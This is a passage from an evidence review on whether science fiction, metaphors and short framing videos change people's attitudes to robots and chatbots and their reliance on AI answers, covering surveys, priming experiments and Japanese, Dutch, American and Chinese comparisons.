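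Later surveys disagree even about the direction of the link. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 US adults about uploading a human mind to a computer and about terraforming (making other planets habitable), neither of which exists yet. Frequent science fiction viewers were more supportive of both. For terraforming, how absorbed people said they felt while watching accounted for nearly all of the link. However, the researchers automatically gave people who rarely watched science fiction an absorption score of zero, so the measures of viewing and absorption overlap by design.

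In *The Future of Farming*, a survey of 601 Californians in early 2025, Bingaman and Tellesen (2025) found that frequent viewers of science fiction were more likely to expect AI to harm agriculture. The researchers suggest that people may associate AI with post-apocalyptic films, in which food is scarce. The result may also be due to chance, since the other ten outcomes had no significant link to science fiction viewing. Those outcomes were how people expected AI to affect society, whether they supported four uses of it on farms, and how much they trusted five kinds of developer, from the government to farmers.

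The results are easier to compare when stated as predicted differences between people who watch science fiction almost daily and people who watch it less than a few times a month.

| Outcome | Survey | Gap | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for mind uploading | 1,015 US adults, 2024 | +0.93 | 0 to 4 |
| Support for terraforming | 1,015 US adults, 2024 | +0.48 | 0 to 4 |
| Support for AI six months later | Brewer and colleagues | +0.06 (not significant) | 0 to 4 |
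| Trust in technology companies to develop AI for farming | Bingaman and Tellesen | 0.00 (not significant) | 1 to 5 |
| Belief that AI will be good for farming | Bingaman and Tellesen | −0.33 | 1 to 4 |

The gaps are largest for technologies that nobody has used. Fiction may matter most where people have no experience, but people already fascinated by uploaded minds may also be more likely to watch science fiction.

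### Which machines people have in mind

None of the three surveys in the table separated friendly machines from hostile ones. If films like *WALL-E* raise support for AI and films like *The Terminator* lower it by the same amount, someone who watches both kinds equally would show no change, and a question about how often they watch science fiction would miss both effects. Brewer and colleagues suggest that opposing effects like these may explain their null result. That result is therefore weak evidence against an effect of friendly stories.

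Sorting the films beforehand would help, but researchers disagree on how to do it. Riek and colleagues list Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* as a negative portrayal, while Brewer and colleagues name its robots among the helpful and heroic ones.

The fictional machines people think of first are mostly hostile. Brewer and colleagues asked 1,936 people what they thought of when they heard "artificial intelligence", and 203 mentioned science fiction. *The Terminator* or its computer Skynet came up 35 times, and *Star Trek*, which features the helpful android Data, came up five times. Respondents who mentioned science fiction were neither more nor less supportive of AI than the others.

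In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) found a similar imbalance in interviews with 60 students in Budapest, aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied technical subjects. When asked to imagine a terrible future with AI and robots, many readily described uprisings and machine dictatorships, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. When asked to imagine a wonderful one, they tended to describe better healthcare or a robot that does the dishes. Vicsek and Pinter call this difference an imagination gap. Fifty students brought up science fiction unprompted, but the interviews contained only a few references to positive examples, one of which was *Her*.

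Friendly stories seem unlikely to have produced much trust in people who can barely recall any. But these students grew up mainly on Western films, and a similar study in Japan might find a smaller gap. People may also absorb a general impression that machines are kind without knowing where it came from.

The interviews also show a problem with counting the films people have watched. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," and others knew the plots from jokes and memes. If people who never watch science fiction still pick up its ideas, comparing viewers with non-viewers will underestimate the stories' influence. A few students reacted against the films' gloom and became more positive about AI.

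Most of the students regarded science fiction as exaggerated but partly plausible, and only two thought it highly realistic. Belief in its realism may matter more than the number of films someone has seen. Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) surveyed 1,222 people in the United States in spring 2020 for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*. Those who thought entertainment depicted AI realistically were more likely to see it as a potential emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as a surveillance tool or a threat to jobs. These expectations could have shaped the belief rather than the reverse, since someone who already thinks a machine could love them will find *Her* more realistic.

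### People who like machines choose films about them

Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably interested in technology in the first place. That interest alone could produce their main result, a correlation of 0.28 between the number of robot films people had seen and how much they liked robots. If interest in technology had a correlation of 0.53 with each, the two would correlate at 0.53 × 0.53, or 0.28, even if no film had changed anyone's mind. Correlations of 0.53 would be strong, but with more modest ones of 0.4, interest would still account for 0.16 of the 0.28.

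The survey by Brewer and colleagues gives some support to this explanation. After they controlled for how closely people followed technology news, how much they relied on technology and how far they deferred to scientists, almost no link remained between science fiction and support for AI. The comparison is imperfect because Riek and colleagues asked about feelings towards robots, not support for AI.

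Following the same people over time reduces the problem of self-selection, since researchers can compare people who started with the same attitude. But if the films someone saw at age ten made them warmer towards machines, their answer in March 2020 already reflected that warmth, and adjusting for the answer removes it. Measuring six months of adult viewing is no substitute for measuring childhood viewing. Experiments that assign people to watch a film avoid self-selection, but they test only a single evening's exposure.

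Selective memory could bias the results in the same direction as self-selection. People who feel at ease with robots may more easily remember the fictional robots they liked. They would then appear to have seen more friendly robots than nervous people who watched the same films.

### Liking robots and believing a chatbot

All these surveys measure attitudes, expectations or intentions, not reliance. A retired person can feel calm about a robot that fetches water and still doubt what it says about their pills. Even the questions about trust in the Californian survey concern the organisations that develop AI, not the answers AI gives. None of the researchers gave respondents a wrong answer to see who would accept it.

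Even on the very generous assumptions that films caused the whole correlation of 0.28 and that liking robots amounts to trusting an assistant, films would raise reliance by about 0.06 standard deviations. This is 0.28 multiplied by 0.2, the approximate link between trust and reliance in the flood-barrier experiment. Researchers would need roughly 2,500 participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect that small.

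The age of the robot studies adds to the uncertainty. When Riek and colleagues did their survey in 2010, the robots that people owned were mostly vacuum cleaners, lawnmowers and toys, so people had few sources other than films for their ideas about clever machines. The survey by Brewer and colleagues also predates ChatGPT. None of the newer surveys repeats the older questions with chatbot users, so they neither confirm nor overturn the link between film robots and warmer attitudes. They do make a general rule about science fiction and AI look unlikely. Pintér (2026) similarly concludes in a literature review that the influence of science fiction on the public is complex and depends heavily on context.

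Vicsek and Pinter come closest to comparing views before and after chatbots arrived, because they interviewed half of their students in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. The later group drew less on films and more on their own use of tools such as ChatGPT. The two groups were different people, so this does not show that anyone's view changed. Some students thought the old plots were more believable now that machines could talk so fluently, while others thought that using a chatbot showed how exaggerated the films had been.

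## Experiments that change what people are told about the machine

Experiments avoid the surveys' self-selection problem because researchers randomly assign each participant a film, text or description. Very few have used actual fiction. Most have used a sentence, a metaphor or a short video, which is easier to control but much less like growing up with *Doraemon*.

### A film and a short story

In the mid-2010s, for *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students, mostly women in their early twenties, to watch one of two full-length films. *Robot and Frank* is about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory who befriends the service robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* is about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine, and has nothing to do with robots. The students filled in a questionnaire straight after the film and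 another about 16 days later.

The robot film gave its viewers a clearer idea of what a service robot is for. On a five-point scale, they scored one point higher than the other group, and the gap was still 0.97 points two weeks later. This large effect is not surprising, because one item measured whether people could name chores that a robot could do for the elderly, and the viewers had just watched a 90-minute film in which a robot did them.

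Participants' willingness to use or buy such a robot hardly differed between groups. It was 0.16 points higher in the robot group after the film (margin of error about 0.5 either way) and 0.12 points higher two weeks later. Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect route. People with a clearer idea of robots felt more strongly that robots fitted their own lives and principles, and people who felt this were more willing to use one. Multiplying the steps gives a statistically significant effect of 0.30 points (1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79). Random assignment covers only the first step, from the film to a clearer idea of robots. The other two are correlations between answers on the same questionnaire, and "this is in line with my principles" is not very different from "I could imagine using one". The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea of robots may put some people off, which would cancel out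 part of the gain.

How absorbed people felt in the film made no difference to the results, contrary to what the absorption account predicts. The film may also give viewers reason to doubt the robot's judgement, even if they admire its devotion. Frank talks it into helping him with burglaries, and it agrees because the planning keeps his mind active.

In *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots*, Mara and Appel (2015) describe an experiment in which 75 people at a technology museum in Austria met the Telenoid, a puppet-sized android that transmits a human operator's voice, facial expressions and gestures. Beforehand, some read a short story about the Telenoid, some read a factual leaflet about it, and some read nothing. The story readers found the android less eerie than either of the other groups did. OnFiction's *Research Bulletin* (2015) adds that the operator did not know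 what each person had read, and so could not have deliberately been friendlier to the story readers.

The leaflet group makes this experiment valuable because it suggests that a story can make a robot seem less eerie when facts about the same robot do not. Readers of the story also saw the Telenoid as more human-like, a form of anthropomorphism that statistically accounted for the drop in eeriness. However, nobody asked the Telenoid for advice, and because a person was speaking through it, any trust in its words would partly have been trust in a human.

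### One chatbot, three introductions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023) studied chatbots rather than robots. Science fiction about AI companions was part of the inspiration, which Pataranutaporn mentions alongside the placebo effect in medicine in ASU News' *Friend or foe?*. The experiment itself used only a brief statement. Before participants talked to a mental-health chatbot for about half an hour, the researchers told some that it cared about their wellbeing, some that it had no motives, and some that it would try to deceive them. Of the 310 participants, 160 talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, and 150 talked to a version of ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s.

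Participants were more likely to accept that the chatbot was caring than that it was manipulative. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told it was caring agreed afterwards, compared with 44% of those told it was manipulative. This seems to conflict with the suggestion that a few stories about killer robots could outweigh many about helpful ones, though these participants could also judge the chatbot by its behaviour, which was polite.

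The supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* lists the average ratings for the GPT-3 chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |

The first two columns give the relevant comparison for friendly stories. With roughly 53 people in each group, the gaps for empathy and advice are larger than chance would easily produce. The gap for trustworthiness is 0.54 points with a margin of error of about 0.65, so the true difference could be zero. The claim about stories requires that expecting an AI to be benevolent leads people to expect it to be competent, and the higher rating for advice looks like that effect. But the effect is more likely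 to appear in mental health, where kindness is part of being good at the job, than in tasks such as keeping a calendar.

With ELIZA, the introductions made almost no difference. Average trustworthiness ratings were close to 2 in all three groups, including the one given a kind description, and participants strongly agreed that the program often said things that made no sense.

The researchers also describe a feedback loop in which a user who expects warmth writes warmly, the chatbot replies in kind, and the user feels confirmed. They scored how positive each message was and tracked the scores over the conversation. Among people who considered the GPT-3 chatbot manipulative, both sides became more negative. Among those who considered it caring, the chatbot's messages became slightly more positive but the users' messages did not. Over forty messages, these trends amount to a fall of about 0.07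 in the chatbot's score in the first group and a rise of about 0.03 in the second, on a scale from −1 to 1. A second scoring method confirmed the fall, but the rise just missed statistical significance.

It is also unclear what causes what, since these trends compare people by the motive they named after the conversation, not by the introduction they were randomly assigned. Someone whose conversation went badly had good reason to conclude that the chatbot was manipulative. The loop is plausible, and it would matter for sycophancy if users' expectations could make an assistant agree with them more. Pataranutaporn and colleagues have better evidence for an unpleasant loop than for a friendly one.

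MIT News mentions that a flattering introduction could lead people to follow incorrect advice. This is conjecture, because the experiment included no advice with known errors.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, also measured what people did with wrong answers. In their first experiment, in November 2024, 470 US adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of three videos about language models, or no video. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator, opening and account of how the models learn from data. One presented language models as machines and explained how they predict the next word. Another presented them as tools and gave tips on wording requests. The third presented them as companions. It compared talking to one with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you",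 and its drawings showed the model as a little robot instead of a box.

Participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired. The average was 2.76 on a seven-point scale after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. The difference was about half a point both for cognitive capacities such as reasoning (5.00 against 4.47) and for emotional ones such as having intentions (2.15 against 1.62). Ratings of physiological capacities stayed near the bottom of the scale. The companion video mentioned five of the 40 capacities, but the effect remained without them, so viewers had drawn conclusions of their own. An average of 2.15 means that most people still very much doubted that chatbots have an emotional life.

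Trust followed a different pattern. The message presenting language models as caring companions left viewers with less trust in the models' results than the message presenting them as useful tools. Companion viewers averaged 4.31 (95% confidence interval 4.09 to 4.53) and tool viewers 4.77 (4.56 to 4.99), and the intervals do not overlap.

Some of this gap may exist because the tool video raised trust, not because the companion video lowered it, since people who saw the machine video or no video came in between. The tool video's tips on getting useful answers probably made the models seem more dependable, and it ended on the subject of reliable information. The question was also about results rather than intentions.

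### Eight questions and an assistant that was half wrong

The second experiment took place nine months later with 604 US adults who used chatbots no more than twice a week. After watching the same videos, or none, they answered eight factual questions with two options each, such as whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. Each question came with an answer of about 100 words, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o and attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta.

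Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly. In each set of four, two answers contradicted themselves. For example, one correctly stated that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but then mentioned a complete ban on diving there.

Participants chose the same answer as Theta 75.5% of the time. They agreed with 79.7% of its wrong answers and 70.7% of its right ones, a difference that just misses statistical significance. They could not tell when it was wrong. The questions were obscure, and some of the wrong answers may have sounded more natural than the right ones. Participants did not record their own answers before seeing Theta's, so an unknown number of those who "followed" a wrong answer already believed it.

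The videos barely changed how often people agreed with Theta.

| Video | Agreement with Theta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 71.5% to 80.5% |
| Machine | 75.1% | 69.6% to 79.9% |
| Tool | 74.4% | 68.9% to 79.3% |
| Companion | 76.6% | 71.3% to 81.1% |

The companion group agreed with Theta more often than the group without a video, but by less than one percentage point. Each figure has a margin of error of about five points, so a jump of 15 points is unlikely, but the true difference could easily be a few points in either direction. If agreement with wrong answers rose by three points, a user would accept three more errors for every hundred the assistant made. For an assistant that is wrong 5% of the time, that is three more accepted errors in every 2,000 answers.

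A second gap in the evidence is that the figures for each video combine right and wrong answers. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the videos affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently, because they did not expect participants to know which answers were right. The companion video could have raised agreement with wrong answers by ten points without raising agreement with right ones. Total agreement would then have risen by only five points, which the intervals do not clearly exclude.

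In an exploratory analysis in the same paper, people who attributed more cognitive capacities to language models agreed with Theta more often, while attributing emotional capacities had no clear link with agreement. The flood-barrier experiment showed a similar split between competence trust and emotional trust. In Chen and colleagues' data, each extra point on the cognitive scale went with about three percentage points more agreement. The companion video raised scores on that scale by about half a point, so if the link is causal, the video should have raised agreement by about one and a half percentage points.

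That is close to the difference the researchers observed, and also close to zero. Distinguishing a difference that small from zero with eight questions per person would take at least 1,500 people in each group, ten times as many as took part. The result rules out a very large effect of the companion message on factual questions but provides little evidence for or against a small one.

The machine video did change one thing. All groups were warier of answers that contradicted themselves, agreeing with 62% of them compared with 85% of the consistent ones. Among people who had watched the machine video, agreement with contradictory answers was 57% and agreement with consistent ones 87%. The video therefore made people more selective without making them more sceptical overall. (Whether messages like this could work as a remedy is a matter for the section on design.)

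Being selective did not help participants get more answers right, though. They chose the correct option for about 45% of the questions whether or not Theta's answer contradicted itself, because half of the contradictory answers had the right conclusion. The experiment was designed so that contradictions were not a sign of error, but spotting them is a good habit when they are.

Using the assistant also seems to have weakened the companion message. Companion viewers who rated the models' cognitive capacities before using Theta gave an average of 5.83, while those who rated them afterwards gave 5.41. The evidence for this drop is fairly weak (p = 0.042), and Theta contradicted itself in half its answers, which few real assistants do. Still, the drop fits the expectation that first impressions matter less once people have seen a system at work.

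### A five-minute video and a childhood of stories

The companion video makes a claim about language models, which viewers can reject as they would an advertisement. It has no plot and no robot that risks itself for anyone, so it doesn't test the effect of a story. Viewers also see it only once, and a single viewing can't show the effect of repeated exposure.

Everyone in the experiment, including the comparison group, had presumably grown up with stories about friendly and hostile robots. The experiment therefore measures how five more minutes of video affect adults who already have opinions. In the first experiment, 86% of the participants had already used ChatGPT. If childhood stories had made all of them too trusting, the effect would be the same in every group, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

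In some ways, however, the video was more likely to have an effect than a story is. It was about the same technology that people used minutes later, whereas someone who read *Doraemon* at eight would have to apply an expectation about a robot cat to a chatbot twenty years later. So the small effect of the video is neither an upper nor a lower limit for the effect of fiction.

Trivia questions are also unlikely to show the effects of expecting a machine to be benevolent, which should matter more when the machine flatters people. Chen and colleagues call for research on more personal and higher-stakes uses.

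### Metaphors, sham AI and a chart of values

Researchers have also changed people's expectations with a few words and then watched their behaviour. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020) had 260 people plan a holiday with what seemed to be a chatbot but was a human operator. The operator did not know how the researchers had described the chatbot to each participant. Some descriptions compared it to someone warm but not very competent, such as a toddler, and others to someone competent but not very warm, such as a shrewd executive.

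Participants who expected little competence liked the chatbot better, found it easier to use and were more willing to use it again. Khadpe and colleagues explain this as a contrast effect, in which people judge a system by how far it exceeds or falls short of their expectations. The result fits the disappointment mechanism. Expecting warmth had the opposite effect from expecting competence. People who expected a warm chatbot talked to it for longer and were more willing to cooperate with it, as if they had found the warmth they expected.

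The longer conversations are a change in behaviour, and they suggest one way people could come to over-rely on an assistant without becoming more gullible. A person who enjoys an assistant's company may ask it more questions, and if they accept the same share of wrong answers as before, they will end up with more wrong beliefs. The researchers did not plant any errors, so this remains a guess.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reports an experiment that gave people cues about the machine's mind, instead of a metaphor, before they used a companion AI for the first time. The results, from a small sample, suggest the hypothesis that denying the AI a mind may lower its appeal as a companion more than affirming one raises it. Chen and colleagues found nearly the reverse for ratings of mental capacities, which the companion video raised but the machine video did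 not lower. The two studies measured different outcomes, so both could be right.

In placebo experiments, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when it isn't. For *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), researchers told participants that an AI would analyse their webcam image and choose word puzzles to suit them. This description raised expectations, and people who believed they had this help rated their own performance more highly, but the researchers found no significant effect on the number of errors.

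A later experiment did find a change in performance. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), people who thought an AI was assisting them did better and responded faster, even if the researchers had told them to expect poor performance. The participants evidently arrived with a faith in AI that a discouraging description did not remove. That makes it more plausible that something in their past matters more than what an experimenter tells them. It could be fiction, but it could equally be advertising or experience with other software. Neither experiment measured reliance, because the AI was a sham and gave no advice to follow.

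Describing the AI did change how much people relied on it in a writing experiment. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues asked 149 people in India and the United States to write short texts, on topics such as their favourite food or holiday, with an AI that suggested wording. Most participants first saw a bar chart of the AI's supposed values on subjects such as religion and security. The researchers had made the chart from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international survey. Seeing the chart reduced the AI's share of the final text by 20% on average.

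The chart seems to have reminded people that the suggestions came from a particular point of view, although it might have been expected to work like a mild version of the companion video, since having values is a rather human trait. The task probably matters too. Everyone knows more than an AI about their own favourite holiday and can write the sentence themselves. Chen and colleagues' participants couldn't rely on their own knowledge in this way, since few people have independent views on Port Royal. Gao and colleagues' result doesn't measure over-reliance, because a text about a favourite food has no correct version.

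Radiologists can check the machine's opinion against their own, and the images they read have right answers. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its pitfalls, or both, or showed them no video. The radiologists then classified 15 mammography examinations with the help of 30 AI suggestions, 8 of which were deliberately wrong. A companion experiment varied how much the AI explained. Across the two experiments, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions and tended to follow both the correct and the incorrect suggestions. Neither the videos nor the explanations did much to change this.

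The radiology experiment averaged fewer than 20 people per group, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Its videos were also about how well AI works, not whether it is kind. But the result agrees with Chen and colleagues' even though the populations were very different, with videos swaying people with years of training no more than people guessing at trivia.

### Beliefs changed more than reliance

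| Study | What people saw | What changed | Known errors in the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues | A film about a friendly robot | Clearer idea of service robots; little change in willingness to use one | No |
| Mara and Appel | A short story about an android | The android seemed less eerie | No |
| Pataranutaporn and colleagues | A statement about the chatbot's motives | Higher ratings of empathy and advice | No |
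| Khadpe and colleagues | A metaphor for the chatbot | Longer conversations if the metaphor was warm | No |
| Gao and colleagues | A chart of the AI's values | A smaller share of AI-written text | No |
| Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues | Videos about the strengths or pitfalls of AI | Little | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | A video about caring language models | More mental capacities attributed; hardly any change in agreement | Yes |

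Part of the gap between beliefs and reliance may come from how researchers measure beliefs. People who have just watched a video about caring language models and are then asked whether language models have intentions can guess what the researchers are interested in, and they can easily raise their answer by half a point. Deciding between 7 and 30 seconds is different because there is a right answer, which the video did not mention. If this explains the gap, the videos changed beliefs less than the ratings suggest.

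The other possibility is that the descriptions did change people's beliefs, but not the beliefs that affect reliance. Whether people accept a factual answer seems to depend on how competent they think the machine is and whether they have any other basis for judging the answer. Friendly descriptions mostly affect how warm and human-like the machine seems. If so, even much friendlier descriptions would hardly change how people answer trivia questions.

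None of these experiments both used fiction and measured whether people accepted wrong answers. The two that used fiction involved robots and contained no errors, and the two with errors used factual videos. A researcher could combine them without much difficulty by showing *Robot and Frank* to one group and *Safety Not Guaranteed* to another, then giving everyone Theta's eight questions, asking for their own answers first.

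## Surveys and interviews on attitudes to AI in different countries

People in Japan have had stories about kind machines, such as Astro Boy and Doraemon, for decades, which is far more exposure than any experiment can provide. Comparing countries cannot isolate the effect of these stories, but it can provide evidence against one. If Japanese people are no fonder of machines than people in other rich countries, either the stories have little effect or something else cancels it out.

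### Japanese and Dutch attitudes to robots

*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) reports two online experiments with Japanese and Dutch participants, one with younger adults and one with older adults. The researchers used the Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale, a questionnaire with 14 statements about dealing with robots, their influence on society and robots that have emotions. They also used an implicit association test, which times people as they sort pictures and words with two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with bad words than when they share one with good words has, by this measure, worse associations with robots than with humans.

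On the questionnaire, which is scored from 14 to 70 with higher scores meaning more negative attitudes, the younger Japanese participants scored 38.0 and the younger Dutch participants 43.6. But the Japanese participants in this group were also six years older on average. After the researchers adjusted for age and education, nationality accounted for about 2% of the variation, and the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference was not significant in the older group either (p = 0.086), and the reported overall averages for that group were nearly the same, at 36.3 for the Japanese and 36.1 for the Dutch.

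The difference also appeared in different parts of the questionnaire depending on age. Among younger people, the Dutch were more negative about robots with emotions. Among older people, they were more negative about dealing with robots, such as having to talk to one. A general fondness for robots, of the kind that a childhood with *Doraemon* might produce, should have shown up in the same part of the questionnaire for both age groups.

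On the timed test, Dutch and Japanese participants both showed a slight preference for humans, and neither experiment found a significant difference between the countries. Dutch participants who gave more negative answers on the questionnaire also tended to show more negative associations on the test, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31, but the correlations in the Japanese sample were close to zero.

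Diana and colleagues suggest that Japan regards itself as a robot-friendly country, so Japanese respondents may present themselves accordingly. Alternatively, people may have pictured one sort of robot while answering the questionnaire and then seen photographs of different ones in the test. Survey answers from Japan may partly reflect the country's reputation, which makes it harder to use them to explain that reputation.

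The sample is a weakness because only 320 of the 669 recruits completed both measures, and 58% of the Japanese recruits dropped out, compared with 44% of the Dutch. If people who were bored by robots were more likely to drop out, the remaining Japanese participants would seem keener on robots than the original group.

### The Aibo owners

An earlier study also cast doubt on Japan's love of robots. In *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005) gave a version of the same questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese people, most of them students. The Japanese participants were more worried than the others about what robots would do to society. The Chinese participants lived in the Netherlands, so their answers are weak evidence of Chinese attitudes.

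In a later and larger survey, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) collected answers from 467 people in seven countries, about half of them through fan sites for Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Answers were scored from 1 to 5, with higher scores being more negative. The averages are less clear than Yam and colleagues suggest when they cite the survey as a case in which Westerners reacted more positively to machines than people in the East.

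| Country | Share recruited from Aibo fan sites | Dealing with robots | Robots' influence on society | Robots and emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 1.49 | 2.32 | 2.77 |
| Japan | 60% | 1.75 | 2.63 | 2.84 |
| China | 55% | 2.17 | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 1.67 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| Germany | 38% | 2.10 | 2.94 | 2.49 |
| Netherlands | 32% | 2.05 | 2.61 | 2.71 |
| Mexico | 24% | 3.64 | 3.09 | 2.30 |

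The Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots, but the Japanese were significantly less negative than the Germans and the Chinese. Bartneck and colleagues conclude that the Japanese worry about the impact of robots on society, yet on that part of the questionnaire they were the third least worried of the seven nationalities. They scored highest on unease about robots and emotions, although only the difference from the Germans was significant. The survey shows that the Japanese were fairly relaxed about robots apart from this unease, so it contradicts the picture of a robot-loving Japan less than its reputation suggests.

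The first column of the table gives reason to be wary of the others. Fans of a robot dog were less negative than other people, and the American and Japanese samples contained the most fans. Nationality still mattered when the researchers included fan status in their statistical analysis. But Americans who join an online club for a robot dog are not typical of Americans in general, and only five of the 21 Mexicans were fans. The university part of the sample is also almost the same size as the earlier one, with 54 Japanese and 28 Dutch respondents, so the two surveys may share participants, in which case they are not independent evidence.

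Bartneck and colleagues propose that the Japanese worry about robots because they see many of them, particularly in the media, and so know more about their shortcomings. Diana and colleagues found the Japanese slightly more positive and suggest much the same cause, since exposure can also make robots feel normal. Exposure could explain either result, so neither is evidence that it is the cause.

### Professors, pleasant words and weapons

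An earlier study also found a split between what people report and how quickly they react. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, surveyed 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. Since 95% of the Japanese academics were men, the fairest comparison is between the men in each group. The Japanese had far more experience of robots, from reading about them to building them. They were about half a point more favourable to robots than the Americans, both on a seven-point scale of preference between robots and humans and on an eleven-point scale of warmth. Both groups clearly preferred humans. On a timed test with pleasant and unpleasant words, their average scores were identical.

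A second timed test used pictures of weapons. Both groups associated weapons with robots more than with people, and the association was stronger among the American men than the Japanese men (0.23 against 0.15, on a scale from −2 to 2). Of all the results from Japan, this one looks most like something films could have caused, since films such as The Terminator show robots as weapons. MacDorman and colleagues warn that such tests can pick up associations that circulate in a culture even if the person taking the test does not believe them. This is usually a drawback, but it is almost an advantage here, because a lifetime of stories might plausibly produce associations that people absorb without endorsing.

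The result is still weak. The gap between older and younger participants was larger than the gap between countries (0.26 against 0.14), and Japanese fiction has plenty of heavily armed robots, such as those in *Gundam*. If the difference between countries does come from fiction, it suggests that Americans have learned to find robots menacing rather than that the Japanese have learned to find them kind.

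MacDorman and colleagues also mention past interviews with Japanese robotics researchers. Several professors and students said that robot heroes in manga had drawn them to the field as children, but other researchers were sceptical of this. Interviewees commonly named Shinto animism as a reason for Japan's acceptance of robots, yet none admitted to believing in it. People who are unsure where their attitudes come from may repeat whichever explanation is popular, which is a problem for any survey that simply asks them whether fiction influenced them.

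### Toy robots and androids

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "robot", which covers both a plastic dog and a machine that could pass for a person. In *Who like androids more*, Bartneck (2008) showed 18 pictures of faces to 54 Americans and 58 Japanese. Nearly all were probably students, since they were recruited from universities. The pictures included toy robots, humanoids such as Honda's Asimo, lifelike androids, computer-generated women and real women from a fashion magazine. He told participants that all the pictures showed robots.

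The Americans liked the faces better on average, at 4.55 against 4.27 on a seven-point scale. But they gave higher ratings than the Japanese only to the pictures that looked more human, and the Japanese rated toy robots and humanoids higher. Four of the six types of picture were in the more humanlike group, which helped the American average. With a different mix of pictures, the same participants might have produced a higher average for Japan.

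Bartneck suggests that the Japanese preference for robots that look like robots may come from popular culture, starting with Astro Boy. This is a reasonable guess, although Astro Boy looks much like a human boy. If it is right, fiction makes people fond of the kind of machine they know from stories, but not of machines in general. A text chatbot looks like neither Asimo nor an android, so it is hard to say which of these preferences would apply to it.

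*Cultural Variations in Human Agent Interaction* (Kanya, 2024), a diploma thesis from Vienna, did not confirm Japan's reputation as the more robot-friendly country. The cultural differences it found concerned particular roles for robots, such as service jobs.

The type of machine is therefore the best-supported reason why these studies disagree, because the Japanese and American preferences reversed within a single experiment. The choice of measure also matters, since the same people showed different attitudes on a questionnaire and a timed test. Differences between samples probably explain some of the remaining disagreement, but nobody has tested this by repeating one of the older surveys with a better sample. Attitudes may also have changed between 2005 and 2022.

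### Chatbots in China, Japan and North America

Studies of chatbots show a clearer difference between East Asia and the West. Researchers asked 675 students of East Asian or European descent at a Canadian university how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a friend, a stranger and a chatbot. Both groups expected to enjoy the chatbot least. Students of European descent rated it one standard deviation below the stranger, and students of East Asian descent rated it about a quarter of a standard deviation below.

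Among the students of East Asian descent, those born outside Canada looked forward to the chatbot a little more than those born there. This suggests that surroundings matter as well as family background. Children's surroundings include stories, but also language, school and the apps people around them use.

The same researchers then surveyed 984 adults in China, Japan and the United States. The Chinese expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than to a stranger, while the Americans expected the opposite. The Japanese also rated the chatbot more favourably, relative to human company, than the Americans did. Participants next read a conversation that left someone feeling emotionally connected to either a chatbot or another person. The Chinese approved of the two cases about equally. The Japanese and the Americans approved less of the chatbot case, by similar amounts.

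Japan did not come out ahead of China, although it should have if a country's stories about kind robots explained these attitudes. The researchers instead point to the role social chatbots already play in Chinese life. Xiaoice, a chatbot designed for companionship, has had more than 600 million registered users since 2014.

The Chinese and Japanese participants were both more inclined than the Americans to anthropomorphise technology, and this statistically accounted for part of their greater enthusiasm for talking to a chatbot. This held after the researchers controlled for how much advanced technology people said they encountered in daily life, though they measured that with a single question. The anthropomorphism could come from fiction, from the animist traditions that other researchers credit for Japan's robots, or from time spent with conversational software. The survey had no question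 about films or comics that could separate these sources.

The researchers excluded everyone who could not say afterwards whether the conversation had been with a chatbot or a person, which removed 10% of the Americans, 29% of the Japanese and 34% of the Chinese. The main differences remained when they included these people. Participants only imagined talking to a chatbot, so they may be wrong about how much they would enjoy it.

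A separate comparison of chatbot services in Japan and the United States found nearly the reverse on anthropomorphism. American users seemed readier to see the chatbot as humanlike, and Japanese users cared more about how well it worked. The results may differ because the first survey asked about emotional companionship and the second about a service, where people may want correctness more than warmth.

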